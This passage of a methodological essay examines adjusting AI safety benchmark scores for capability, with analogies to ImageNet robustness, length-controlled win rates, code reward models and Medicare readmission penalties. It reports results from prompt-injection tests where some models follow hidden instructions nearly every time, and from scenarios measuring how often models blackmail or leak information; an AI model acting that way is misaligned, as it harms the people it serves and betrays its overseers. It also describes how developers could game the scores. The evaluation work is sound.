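However, the logit of a perfect score is infinite. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, avoids this with a smoothed logit, which slightly adjusts the counts. For a model that passes 100 tests out of 100, adding one to both its passes and its failures gives a logit of 4.6, while adding a half to each gives 5.3. That difference is about as large as the one between 98% and 99%. When many models have nearly perfect safety scores, a harder test would be more useful than a better formula, because the models' residuals may depend more on the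 arbitrary constant added to the counts than on their behaviour.

The analyst must also choose which scale to subtract on. Taori and colleagues fit the line to logits but convert the prediction back to a percentage before subtracting it from the model's score. A model that scores 55% when the line predicts 50% therefore gets +5, and so does a model that scores 95% when the line predicts 90%. The first makes 10% fewer errors than predicted, and the second makes 50% fewer. If each error is a harmful answer, the second improvement is more impressive, though both prevent 5 harmful answers per 100 requests.

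### Models with different training data

CLIP's high score may reflect its training data rather than robustness. A baseline of ImageNet models shows how much accuracy a model trained on ImageNet should lose on shifted images. CLIP was trained on other pictures, so ImageNet itself is somewhat unfamiliar to it, and its standard accuracy may understate its ability. If so, the baseline puts CLIP's expected accuracy on shifted images too low, which makes CLIP look more robust than it is.

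Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* by changing which images counted as standard. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, then compared them on a new set of ImageNet-style photos. The YFCC models looked more robust when the standard test was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models did when it came from YFCC, so the advantage went each time to the models that had not trained on the standard images.

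Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two standard tests, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the data. To estimate the constants well, Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets, and did the same for LAION, another collection of captioned pictures. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, across four shifted test sets.

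| Models | ImageNet as the only standard test | Two standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| Trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on ImageNet, in the LAION comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION | +22.59 | +1.30 |

In the comparison with LAION, the baseline explained 98% of the variation on one test set, of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, up from 22%. But adding a second predictor always improves a fit to the same data, and the models in the first three rows were used to fit the baseline. The downloaded models' fall from 22.59 to 1.30 is stronger evidence, because those models were not used in the fit. They still kept an advantage of 7.49 points on renditions.

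Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-like models have no real gain in effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge this result but keep ImageNet as their standard, because by that standard most of these models are clearly more robust than models trained on ImageNet. I think both are right, because they answer different questions. To find out whether CLIP's method of learning makes models robust, researchers should allow for the training data. But someone who needs a program to label sketches only cares that it works, so adjusting away the effect of a useful dataset would be over-adjustment.

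Later work supports the idea that familiarity explains much of the advantage. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on LAION pictures after removing the renditions. This model was consistently much less accurate on renditions than CLIP models trained on equally large samples that included them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, describe the same problem with older tests that use blurred or heavily compressed images. Models trained on web data have already seen many such images, so a high score no longer shows that they can handle something new.

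Training on other data first does seem to bring real gains on some kinds of images. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, fitted a baseline to 78 models trained only on ImageNet, then tested 55 models trained on other data and then on ImageNet. None of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photos much like the originals, but some had far more on sketches. They argue that earlier training helps with kinds of images that ImageNet lacks but doesn't correct biases in ImageNet itself. A single robustness score for all shifts would hide this difference.

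### Which models belong in a safety baseline

For a safety baseline, the most important choice is probably whether to include models with safety training. Taori and colleagues left robustness techniques out of their baseline, and the equivalent here would be to use only models without safety training. A residual would then show how much safer a model is than expected from its capability alone. If the baseline consists of ordinary commercial models, a residual of zero means that a model has had the usual amount of safety work for its capability.

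A model can score above one baseline and below the other. Suppose that without safety training, the expected safety score is 70 − 0.4 × capability, falling with capability because more capable models are better at carrying out harmful requests. With ordinary safety training, it is 60 + 0.3 × capability. A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 78 is then 40 points above the first baseline and 6 points below the second. Its developer could truthfully advertise the 40 points, but the second comparison is more relevant to a buyer choosing between this model and its competitors.

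A baseline without safety training is hard to build for language models. Base models are the obvious candidates, but they may do badly on a test simply because they don't answer questions in the expected way. Developers could instead train assistants without the safety steps and publish their scores. Outsiders can't remove those steps from a closed model, so they would have to rely on the developers for these scores.

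The choice between open and closed models matters too. Closed models behaved better than open ones on average in Petrova and Burden's tests. If part of that gap comes from safety work, a line fitted only to open models will give closed models favorable adjusted scores. But closed models are also poor reference points, because Shi and colleagues' correction requires knowing what each model trained on, which they note is impossible when the training data is private.

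Researchers also can't run a new safety test on a closed model that its developer has withdrawn, so a baseline for that test would have to leave the model out. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, but its history of Anthropic's models is incomplete because the Claude 3 versions were no longer available. The paper also states that its comparison of old and new models can't separate gains in capability from changes in training.

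Comparing new models with old ones can also make the new ones look better than they are, because they may have seen more material resembling the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that a higher score may reflect greater exposure to the task, and tries to make comparisons fairer by giving every model practice before the test.

Replacing old models in the reference group with current ones every year would hide any industry-wide decline in safety, because the reference line would fall too. A fixed baseline would reveal the decline, but after several years it might place almost every model far above or below the line. Publishing results against both baselines would avoid the choice. Lung researchers put the year in the names of their equations, so readers can tell which version of normal a doctor used.

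### Models beyond the reference group

A new model that is more capable than any in the reference group has no equals to compare it with. The analyst has to extend the line beyond the data, which statisticians call extrapolation. If the line really does continue straight, the standard error of a prediction for a new model is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(C_{\text{new}} - \bar{C})^2}{\sum_i (C_i - \bar{C})^2}}$$

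where $s$ is the typical scatter around the line, $n$ is the number of reference models, $C_i$ is the capability of each and $\bar{C}$ is their average capability. With 20 reference models, the error for a new model three standard deviations above the average is only about 20% larger than for an average one.

That figure is reassuring only if the line stays straight, which the formula can't test. The line bends sharply on ImageNet-A, one of the shifted test sets, which consists of photos that a ResNet-50 classifier had labelled wrongly. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, about 0.5%, whatever their standard accuracy. Among stronger models, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Someone who had fitted a line to the weaker models would have expected almost no progress.

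Safety tests can have the same flaw. If researchers build a test from prompts that made one model misbehave, that model will do very badly on it by design, and so may weaker models with similar faults. A later model could then score far above the line because the prompts were chosen for its predecessor's failures.

A trend can also reverse. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 methods for detecting when a classifier receives images unlike its training images, using 56 classifiers with the same ResNet-50 design but different training. Detection improved with classifier accuracy at first, then got worse among classifiers whose advanced training had raised accuracy above the usual level. A line fitted to the less accurate classifiers would have predicted further improvement, so the most accurate ones would have had negative residuals.

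Before using a baseline for a new model, an analyst can test it by leaving out the most capable reference models, refitting the line and checking how well it predicts their scores. If the errors are much larger than the usual scatter, there is little reason to trust the line even further out. Even if the line passes this test, the relationship could still change just beyond the data, so a residual for a record-breaking model should come with a warning that it relies on extrapolation.

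## Adjusted scores tested on language models

An adjusted safety score is useful only if it helps predict how models behave outside the test it came from. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues checked this for several tests of AI agents. They ran the tests on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025, adjusted the scores for capability, and compared the adjusted scores with the same models' behaviour elsewhere.

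### Four tests of AI agents

They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety benchmark. Besides AgentHarm and R-Judge, they used InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it will read, such as an email. Eighteen models have usable results on AgentHarm, R-Judge and InjecAgent, but only five have them on AgentDojo, so it contributes little to the findings.

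The way a benchmark scores answers can determine whether there is anything to adjust. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

F1 on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam. The correlation was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on unsafe and harmless records, but only 0.16 for specificity, the success rate on harmless records. Two researchers scoring the same answers with different metrics could therefore disagree about whether R-Judge needs adjusting for capability.

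### What the adjusted scores predicted

Wang and colleagues compared the safety scores with three other results. The first was success on τ²-bench, in which an agent completes retail tasks over several turns. The second was misalignment safety, which measures how often a model avoids blackmailing someone or leaking information in fictional scenarios that give it a reason to. The third was jailbreak safety, which measures how well a model resists 50 forbidden requests in three kinds of wording designed to defeat refusals.

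To adjust for capability, they ranked the models on the safety score, the outcome and capability, measured as the average of MMLU and GPQA. They regressed the safety and outcome ranks on the capability ranks, then correlated the two sets of residuals. Removing capability from both variables avoids the bias of the ecologists' residual index. Ranking also allows for a curved relationship with capability, as long as it always rises or always falls. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ranks its data before adjusting for capability for the same reason.

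| | Task success | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only one adjusted correlation stands out, the 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that the two tests agree, not that AgentHarm measures safety in general. The result also depends on which models finished AgentHarm. Two models have no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and its interval would include zero.

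Adjusting for capability probably made little difference to this result. Capability was almost unrelated to jailbreak safety, and AgentHarm scores correlate only weakly with GPQA scores, so the unadjusted correlation should also be a little over 0.7.

None of the adjusted safety scores correlated detectably with task success. This is the desired result, because a score that still predicted task success after adjustment might partly measure capability. But with so few models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger. AgentHarm's interval runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so a fairly strong negative correlation remains possible.

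### Residuals for eighteen models

Wang and colleagues report correlations and not a residual for each model, but their table of 18 models has enough data to calculate some. The residuals that follow are new arithmetic from that table, not results from the paper. They use the GPQA scores that the developers reported, in percent, as the only measure of capability. For R-Judge, least squares gives

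$$\text{expected balanced accuracy} = 0.477 + 0.0044 \times \text{GPQA}$$

with a correlation of 0.61. The next table shows six of the models, along with their residuals from a similar line for AgentHarm.

| Model | GPQA | R-Judge balanced accuracy | R-Judge residual | AgentHarm safety | AgentHarm residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 0.85 | +0.12 | 0.61 | +0.02 |
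| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7 | 0.55 | −0.13 | 0.78 | +0.22 |
| Nova-Lite | 42.0 | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.76 | +0.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 33.2 | 0.70 | +0.08 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.52 | −0.09 | 0.89 | +0.37 |

OpenAI's o3-mini recognises unsafe behaviour better than Mixtral-8x22B, an older open model from Mistral, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 against 0.70. But the line predicts 0.81 for o3-mini and 0.62 for Mixtral. After adjustment, o3-mini drops from joint sixth among the 18 models to 13th, while Mixtral rises from 11th to third.

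A company that wants a model to check its agents' records for danger should still choose o3-mini, because it makes fewer mistakes. Mixtral's higher residual is more useful to a researcher who wants to know why a model with so little scientific knowledge spots risks fairly well.

The change of order doesn't depend much on the exact slope. The two models differ by 44 points on GPQA and by 0.06 on R-Judge, so Mixtral has the higher adjusted score whenever the slope is above 0.0014 per point. If we treat the 18 models as independent, the 95% interval for the slope is 0.0013 to 0.0074, almost all of it above that value. A different capability test could change the residuals more. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA.

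For AgentHarm, the correlation with GPQA is only 0.16, and adjustment moves no model by more than two places. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score before and after adjustment, but it is one of the weakest models in the table, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. On InjecAgent, only 39% of this model's outputs were in a valid form, which suggests that it struggles to use tools. Its good AgentHarm score is therefore probably due in part to incompetence.

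Adjusting for GPQA doesn't correct for this incompetence. It slightly increases the model's lead, because the line for AgentHarm slopes gently upward, so it predicts a lower safety score for a weak model. Skill at using tools would be a better size variable for this test than knowledge of science.

### Results that changed as the panel grew

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. Their first seven models had shown a correlation of −0.64, which made it look as if models that were good at recognising harmless behaviour were more willing to do harm.

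They then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, and in a quarter of these groups the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated scores would produce correlations that strong about as often by chance. Specificity's correlation with MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. Adjusting specificity for MMLU using the first nine would have removed most of its variation, even though it hardly depends on MMLU.

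Capability's correlation with misalignment safety also weakened. It was −0.44 among the original 21 models, so more capable models tended to blackmail or leak more. Wang and colleagues then added 19 mostly newer models, and the correlation among all 40 was −0.16. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. A baseline fitted to the original panel would fall as capability rises, so a capable model would get credit for being safer than the baseline predicts. With the new models, the baseline would be nearly flat and this credit would disappear.

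The change may be noise, since its 95% interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78. A different mix of developers doesn't explain it, because groups of 21 models drawn from the larger panel to match the original mix typically had a correlation of −0.17. Newer training methods might explain it, but we can't tell from the data. The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety rose from +0.08 to +0.34, but the interval for that change also includes zero.

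The choice of safety test also matters a great deal for more recent models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran four benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The resulting rankings agreed no more than random rankings would, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 (identical rankings would give 1).

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, yet on AgentDojo they followed the hidden instructions essentially every time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. Part of the disagreement comes from InjecAgent, which could hardly rank the models because 10 of the 12 resisted every attack. Even so, these results add to the case against averaging safety tests into one score.

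### Why models from one developer are not independent

The 0.72 correlation has a wide interval because Wang and colleagues resampled the eight developers of the 19 models instead of the individual models. For each resample, they drew eight developers, allowing repeats, kept all the models of each one drawn, and recalculated the correlation. Some resamples leave out OpenAI and others count all its models several times, so the interval will be wide if the result depends on one company's models.

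Models from one company are related, like the 298 bats in the brain data. They may share training text and methods, and may even derive from the same earlier model. In the 18-model example, all three Mistral models are above the R-Judge line and all three of Meta's Llama models are below it.

The loss of precision can be large. Six of those 18 models are from OpenAI, three each from Meta and Mistral, two from Amazon, and one each from four other developers. If the residuals of any two models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 18 would be about as precise as the average of eight independent models.

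*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, using 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture.

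More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. So even a panel with only one model per developer would not be fully independent, especially if its models were among the most capable.

Family resemblance doesn't appear in every kind of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. All of them tended to make the same errors, but models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

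Biologists account for relatedness with an evolutionary tree, and a similar tree may be possible for language models. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers how models are related by comparing their outputs, and it correctly recovered the known family tree of five Mistral models. Unlike in biology, the ancestors are often still in use, so a dataset can include both Mistral 7B and the models that other developers made from it.

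Developers also differ in how safety changes with capability. In the larger panel, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each developer with at least four models.

| Developer | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and misalignment safety | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
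| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

These figures are very rough. With four models, even a perfect −1.00 would occur by chance about one time in 24. But if the signs are right for Anthropic and Mistral, a single line for all developers describes neither company well, just as a line fitted to land carnivores would be a poor standard for seals.

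After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for about half of the variation in misalignment safety and two-thirds of the variation in jailbreak safety. Correcting for the small number of models lowers these estimates to 34% and 57%. Among three models with similar capability scores, misalignment safety was 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3.

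So this measure of capability leaves real variation in safety unexplained, and a good residual could describe it. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the developers' choices caused this variation, since MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that differ between the companies' models.

### Taking length out of win rates

AI researchers already adjust some published scores, though usually for the length of answers and not for capability. Researchers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges tend to favour long ones. The AlpacaEval benchmark, for example, gives a model 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

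Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change the win rate. Their baseline model, the same version of GPT-4 as the judge, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when they told it to be concise.

Their remedy is a logistic regression for the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

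$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general quality, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The constant $\phi_{m,b}$ is how much length matters, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens out, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds little. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted equation gives an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

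Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator and estimate the direct effect of the model on the judge's choice. Whether the effect of length is undesirable depends on the question, since a longer answer may be better if it includes something the reader needs.

The adjusted win rate for the GPT-4 baseline varied only from 42% to 52% under the same instructions. Adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for that improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Length still had some influence after adjustment. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's adjusted win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length.

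Each model gives 805 answers of different lengths, so Dubois and colleagues can estimate the effect of length from one model's own answers. Adding another model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the existing scores. This advantage would be hard to get with a capability adjustment, because each model has only one overall capability score. Researchers have to estimate the effect of capability by comparing different models, which also differ in many other ways.

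### A code experiment in which subtraction worked

*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examines what improves when someone subtracts the effect of length or formatting from an evaluation score. Length-controlled win rates were the best-known example of this practice. The paper's most successful case used a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would probably like them.

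They took 353 programming problems and made four versions of the solution to each. Two were correct and two had a bug, and one of each pair had added comments. Comments are notes for human readers that don't change what a program does, and the researchers ran every version through the problem's tests to confirm this. They then predicted the reward from several formatting features and subtracted the prediction from the actual reward. The table gives the scores for one problem, cubing each number in a list.

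| Version | Passes the tests | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no comments | yes | −0.984 | −1.424 |
| Correct, with comments | yes | −0.893 | −1.425 |
| Buggy, no comments | no | −1.131 | −1.651 |
| Buggy, with comments | no | −0.955 | −1.556 |

On the raw score, the commented buggy program beats the plain correct one. After adjustment, both correct programs beat both buggy ones.

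Across the problems, adding comments raised the raw score by 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for buggy code. After adjustment, the effects were −0.041 and +0.035, with intervals that include zero. Adjustment barely changed the lead of correct code over buggy code with the same formatting. Plain correct code scored higher than commented buggy code 51% of the time before adjustment and 59% after.

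The adjustment could work this well because half of the correct programs and half of the buggy ones had comments. Formatting therefore contained no information about correctness, and subtracting its effect couldn't remove any. (The adjusted score is still a poor judge of code, since a coin would be right 50% of the time.)

Adjusting for length alone failed because length, like total calories in nutrition, combines things that have different effects. The reward model gave higher scores to code with a block of explanation but lower scores to code with a single added comment line. After Weon and Kang subtracted the effect of length, the advantage of a block of explanation in correct code grew from 0.08 to 0.62.

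Even the adjustment with several features didn't carry over reliably to new kinds of formatting. On three other styles of edit, it reduced the effect of one, overcorrected for another and increased the effect of the third.

### Where agreement with the labels fell

Most evaluations lack such a balanced design. Weon and Kang therefore also tested existing datasets in which a program scores how well a sentence answers a question, and human annotators have marked the correct answers. The surface features included the sentence's length and how many words it shared with the question.

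They measured agreement with the annotators by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. They calculated it for all the sentences and separately for the misleading ones, on which a predictor that uses only surface features gives the wrong answer.

| Dataset | Misleading sentences, before → after | All sentences, before → after |
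|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.706 → 0.882 | 0.932 → 0.836 |
| DuoRC | 0.807 → 0.863 | 0.951 → 0.867 |
| Natural Questions | 0.402 → 0.658 | 0.783 → 0.717 |
| WikiQA | 0.622 → 0.802 | 0.864 → 0.811 |
| TriviaQA | 0.473 → 0.621 | 0.706 → 0.636 |

Adjustment helped on the misleading sentences but hurt overall performance in every dataset. A sentence that repeats the words of a question is more likely to answer it, so subtracting the effect of word overlap removes good evidence along with a superficial cue.

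The gains on misleading sentences are real but less impressive than they look. Weon and Kang chose those sentences because their surface features point the wrong way, so removing the features' influence tends to help. In a simulation, they adjusted a score that didn't depend on the surface feature. Its AUC still rose from 0.903 to 0.987 on the misleading cases, but fell from 0.973 to 0.748 overall.

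When Weon and Kang chose the misleading SQuAD sentences with one annotator's labels and measured the gain with other annotators' labels, the gain fell only from 0.176 to 0.155, so reusing the same labels for both steps doesn't explain the gains. But nobody can apply the adjustment only where it helps, because identifying the misleading sentences requires knowing the right answers. When Weon and Kang instead adjusted the scores of all the sentences that the surface features favoured, agreement with the annotators fell.

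### When good answers also look different

Weon and Kang also used the code experiment to show that subtraction can ruin a sound score. They asked Claude models to rate the same programs for correctness. In the balanced design, formatting explained none of the variation in these ratings. They then kept two programs per problem, one correct and one buggy, and varied how often the correct one had the comments. The programs and their ratings stayed the same. The table shows how often the correct program got the higher rating.

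| Share of problems where the correct program has the comments | Claude Haiku 4.5, before → after | Claude Opus 5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% → 85% | 98% → 98% |
| 70% | 83% → 73% | 98% → 88% |
| 90% | 82% → 57% | 98% → 81% |
| 100% | 82% → 50% | 98% → 71% |

When correct programs always have comments, a judge that responds only to correctness will give higher ratings to programs with comments. A regression attributes this difference to formatting, and subtracting it removes the ratings' information about correctness. In the last row, the adjusted Haiku ratings are no better than chance.

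The usual signs can also make a harmful adjustment look justified. As comments became a better guide to correctness, formatting appeared to explain more of the ratings, up to 71% for Opus 5, which would normally seem to strengthen the case for adjusting. For Haiku, the gain on misleading programs grew from 0.031 to 0.128 while agreement with the tests across all programs got much worse. Weon and Kang's checks rejected the adjustment at every step of this experiment, but in a simulation, equally harmful adjustments passed all the checks the two researchers run beforehand.

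The same problem could easily arise with capability and safety, since more capable models may really be safer on some tests. Adjusting for capability would then hide real differences in safety, just as adjusting for formatting hid Haiku's ability to tell which programs worked.

Adjustment does more harm than good when quality and the surface feature are correlated strongly enough, but the threshold depends on the setting. In one of Weon and Kang's simulations, where the score strongly favoured the surface feature, adjustment stopped helping once the correlation passed about 0.5. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied corrections for style in comparisons between pairs of answers and found thresholds from 0.22 to 0.60. They also proved that the comparisons alone can't separate quality from bias, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Their corrections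 improved the results of five cheap judges but did nothing for the strongest ones, which had little bias to remove.

Weon and Kang conclude that removing a correlation doesn't by itself make a score more valid. They recommend publishing an adjusted score only next to the raw one, together with any loss of agreement across the whole dataset. Calculating that loss requires an independent measure of what the score is supposed to capture. In the code experiment, the programs' tests provided one. The closest equivalent in Wang and colleagues' study is the jailbreak test, which covers only one kind of unsafe behaviour.

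## What a published residual rewards, and other ways to control for capability

The problems described so far arise even when everyone only wants an accurate score. Publishing the score and attaching money to it creates another problem, because a residual rises if either the outcome improves or the expected value falls. American hospitals have faced penalties based on this kind of score since 2012, and researchers still disagree about how much of the apparent improvement was real.

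### Hospitals that recorded more illness

Very sick patients often have to return to hospital soon after going home, so a hospital that treats sicker people has more readmissions. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, therefore compares each hospital's readmissions within 30 days with the number expected from its patients' ages, sexes and recorded illnesses. In simplified form,

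$$\text{adjusted rate} = \text{national rate} \times \frac{\text{observed readmissions}}{\text{expected readmissions}}$$

*Association Between Diagnosis Code Expansion and Changes in 30-Day Risk-Adjusted Outcomes* (Gilstrap, Wadhera and colleagues, 2021) describes the official version, which replaces the observed number with a statistical prediction for that hospital.

Suppose the national rate is 20% and a hospital has 100 readmissions, as many as expected, so its adjusted rate is also 20%. If the staff start recording illnesses they used to leave out, the expected number might rise to 110, and the adjusted rate would fall to 18.2% without any change in care. To get the same result through better care, the hospital would have to prevent nine readmissions.

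A law passed in March 2010 set up penalties for hospitals with too many readmissions after heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, and adjusted readmission rates then fell. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues examined 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014, at 3,259 hospitals that faced the penalties and 1,115 that did not. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, the number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals facing the penalties and 20% at the others, and the team attributed 63% of the fall in readmissions to changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. They couldn't tell whether hospitals were gaming the system. One of the researchers, Andrew Ryan, pointed out that hospitals may have recorded too few diagnoses before.

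Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found a more mundane cause, a change in Medicare's electronic claim form. Until about the end of 2010, the form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses, and 81% of admissions that November listed that many. The new form had room for 25, and by January 70% of admissions listed eleven or more. When Ody and colleagues counted only the first nine diagnoses on every claim, the extra decline in readmissions after the law shrank by 48%, from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points a year.

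They also doubt that gaming would have been easy. Medicare ignores many diagnoses that a hospital records only during the admission it is being judged on, so the hospital would have had to record more illness at the patient's earlier visits.

*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) found the same jump in 48 million hospital stays. The average number of recorded illness categories rose by about 18% when the form changed, both for conditions that carried penalties and for those that didn't. This suggests that the form caused the rise, rather than the penalties. The extra categories only slightly improved predictions of readmission.

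Other researchers think the change hardly mattered for the official scores. In *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019) studied 4.8 million hospital stays, identifying patients' illnesses from hospital claims, outpatient claims and individual doctors' bills, as Medicare does. Expected readmissions jumped significantly when the form changed if they used hospital claims alone, but not if they used all three sources. Gilstrap and colleagues found that limiting hospitals to nine codes changed adjusted readmission rates by less than 0.2 percentage points, even though recorded diagnoses had risen by almost 40% in the hospital data.

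Khera and colleagues say that earlier work, including Ody and colleagues' study, did not use the full set of outpatient claims. Some of Khera's team developed Medicare's measures, so they know them well but also have a stake in the result. The dispute is mainly about the size of the effect. An illness that didn't fit on the hospital's form probably appeared on some doctor's bill, so an expected rate based on many separate records was harder to change.

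Even a baseline with many sources can become outdated if the meaning of a diagnosis changes. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates of changing sepsis severity and burden* compared diagnosis codes with laboratory results over nine years. Patients coded as having acute kidney failure had smaller and smaller changes in creatinine, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the kidneys fail. An expected rate based on the earlier, sicker patients would be too high for the later ones.

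Medicare also has to avoid over-adjustment. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* explains that Medicare ignores diagnoses from the current admission that could be complications of care. Otherwise, a hospital that gave its patients infections could get a higher expected rate because of them.

### How a developer could lower the baseline

With safety scores, higher is better, so a developer gains when the expected score falls. In the introduction's example, expected safety was 40 plus half of capability. Cedar had a capability of 60, a safety score of 70 and a residual of zero. Its developer could raise the residual to +5 by making the model five points safer. It could also run the capability tests with less thinking time or without tools, so that Cedar scored only 50. The expected safety score would fall to 65, and the residual would also be +5.

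On tests where safety falls as capability rises, such as tests of hazardous knowledge, the developer would instead gain by inflating the capability score. It could do this by training the model on questions similar to those in the capability benchmarks, and the higher score would also help with marketing.

These are predictions based on developers' incentives, not reports of what any developer has done. Developers usually want high capability scores because customers pay for capability. For example, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of the published evaluation figures for its Astra model after launch. A low capability score would be most useful to a developer that could show it to a regulator while showing customers a higher one. Outside testers could make this difficult by running many capability tests themselves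 and using each model's best results.

They would also need to know whether they were testing the model or a filter. In Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because filters blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. A residual based on those scores would compare the filters' safety with the models' capability.

Even if nobody manipulates the scores, a dangerous model can have the best residual. Suppose that on a test of hazardous knowledge, the line predicts a safety score of 75 for a weak model and 20 for a strong one, and their actual scores are 70 and 30. The strong model has a residual of +10 and the weak one −5, even though the strong model answers 70% of the questions about weapons correctly and the weak one only 30%.

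Adjustment is also easier to justify for hospitals than for AI developers. Patients are already ill when they arrive, and it would be unfair to blame the hospital for that. But a developer chooses how capable to make its model, so adjusting for capability can excuse the developer for a risk it created.

### Testing the same model twice

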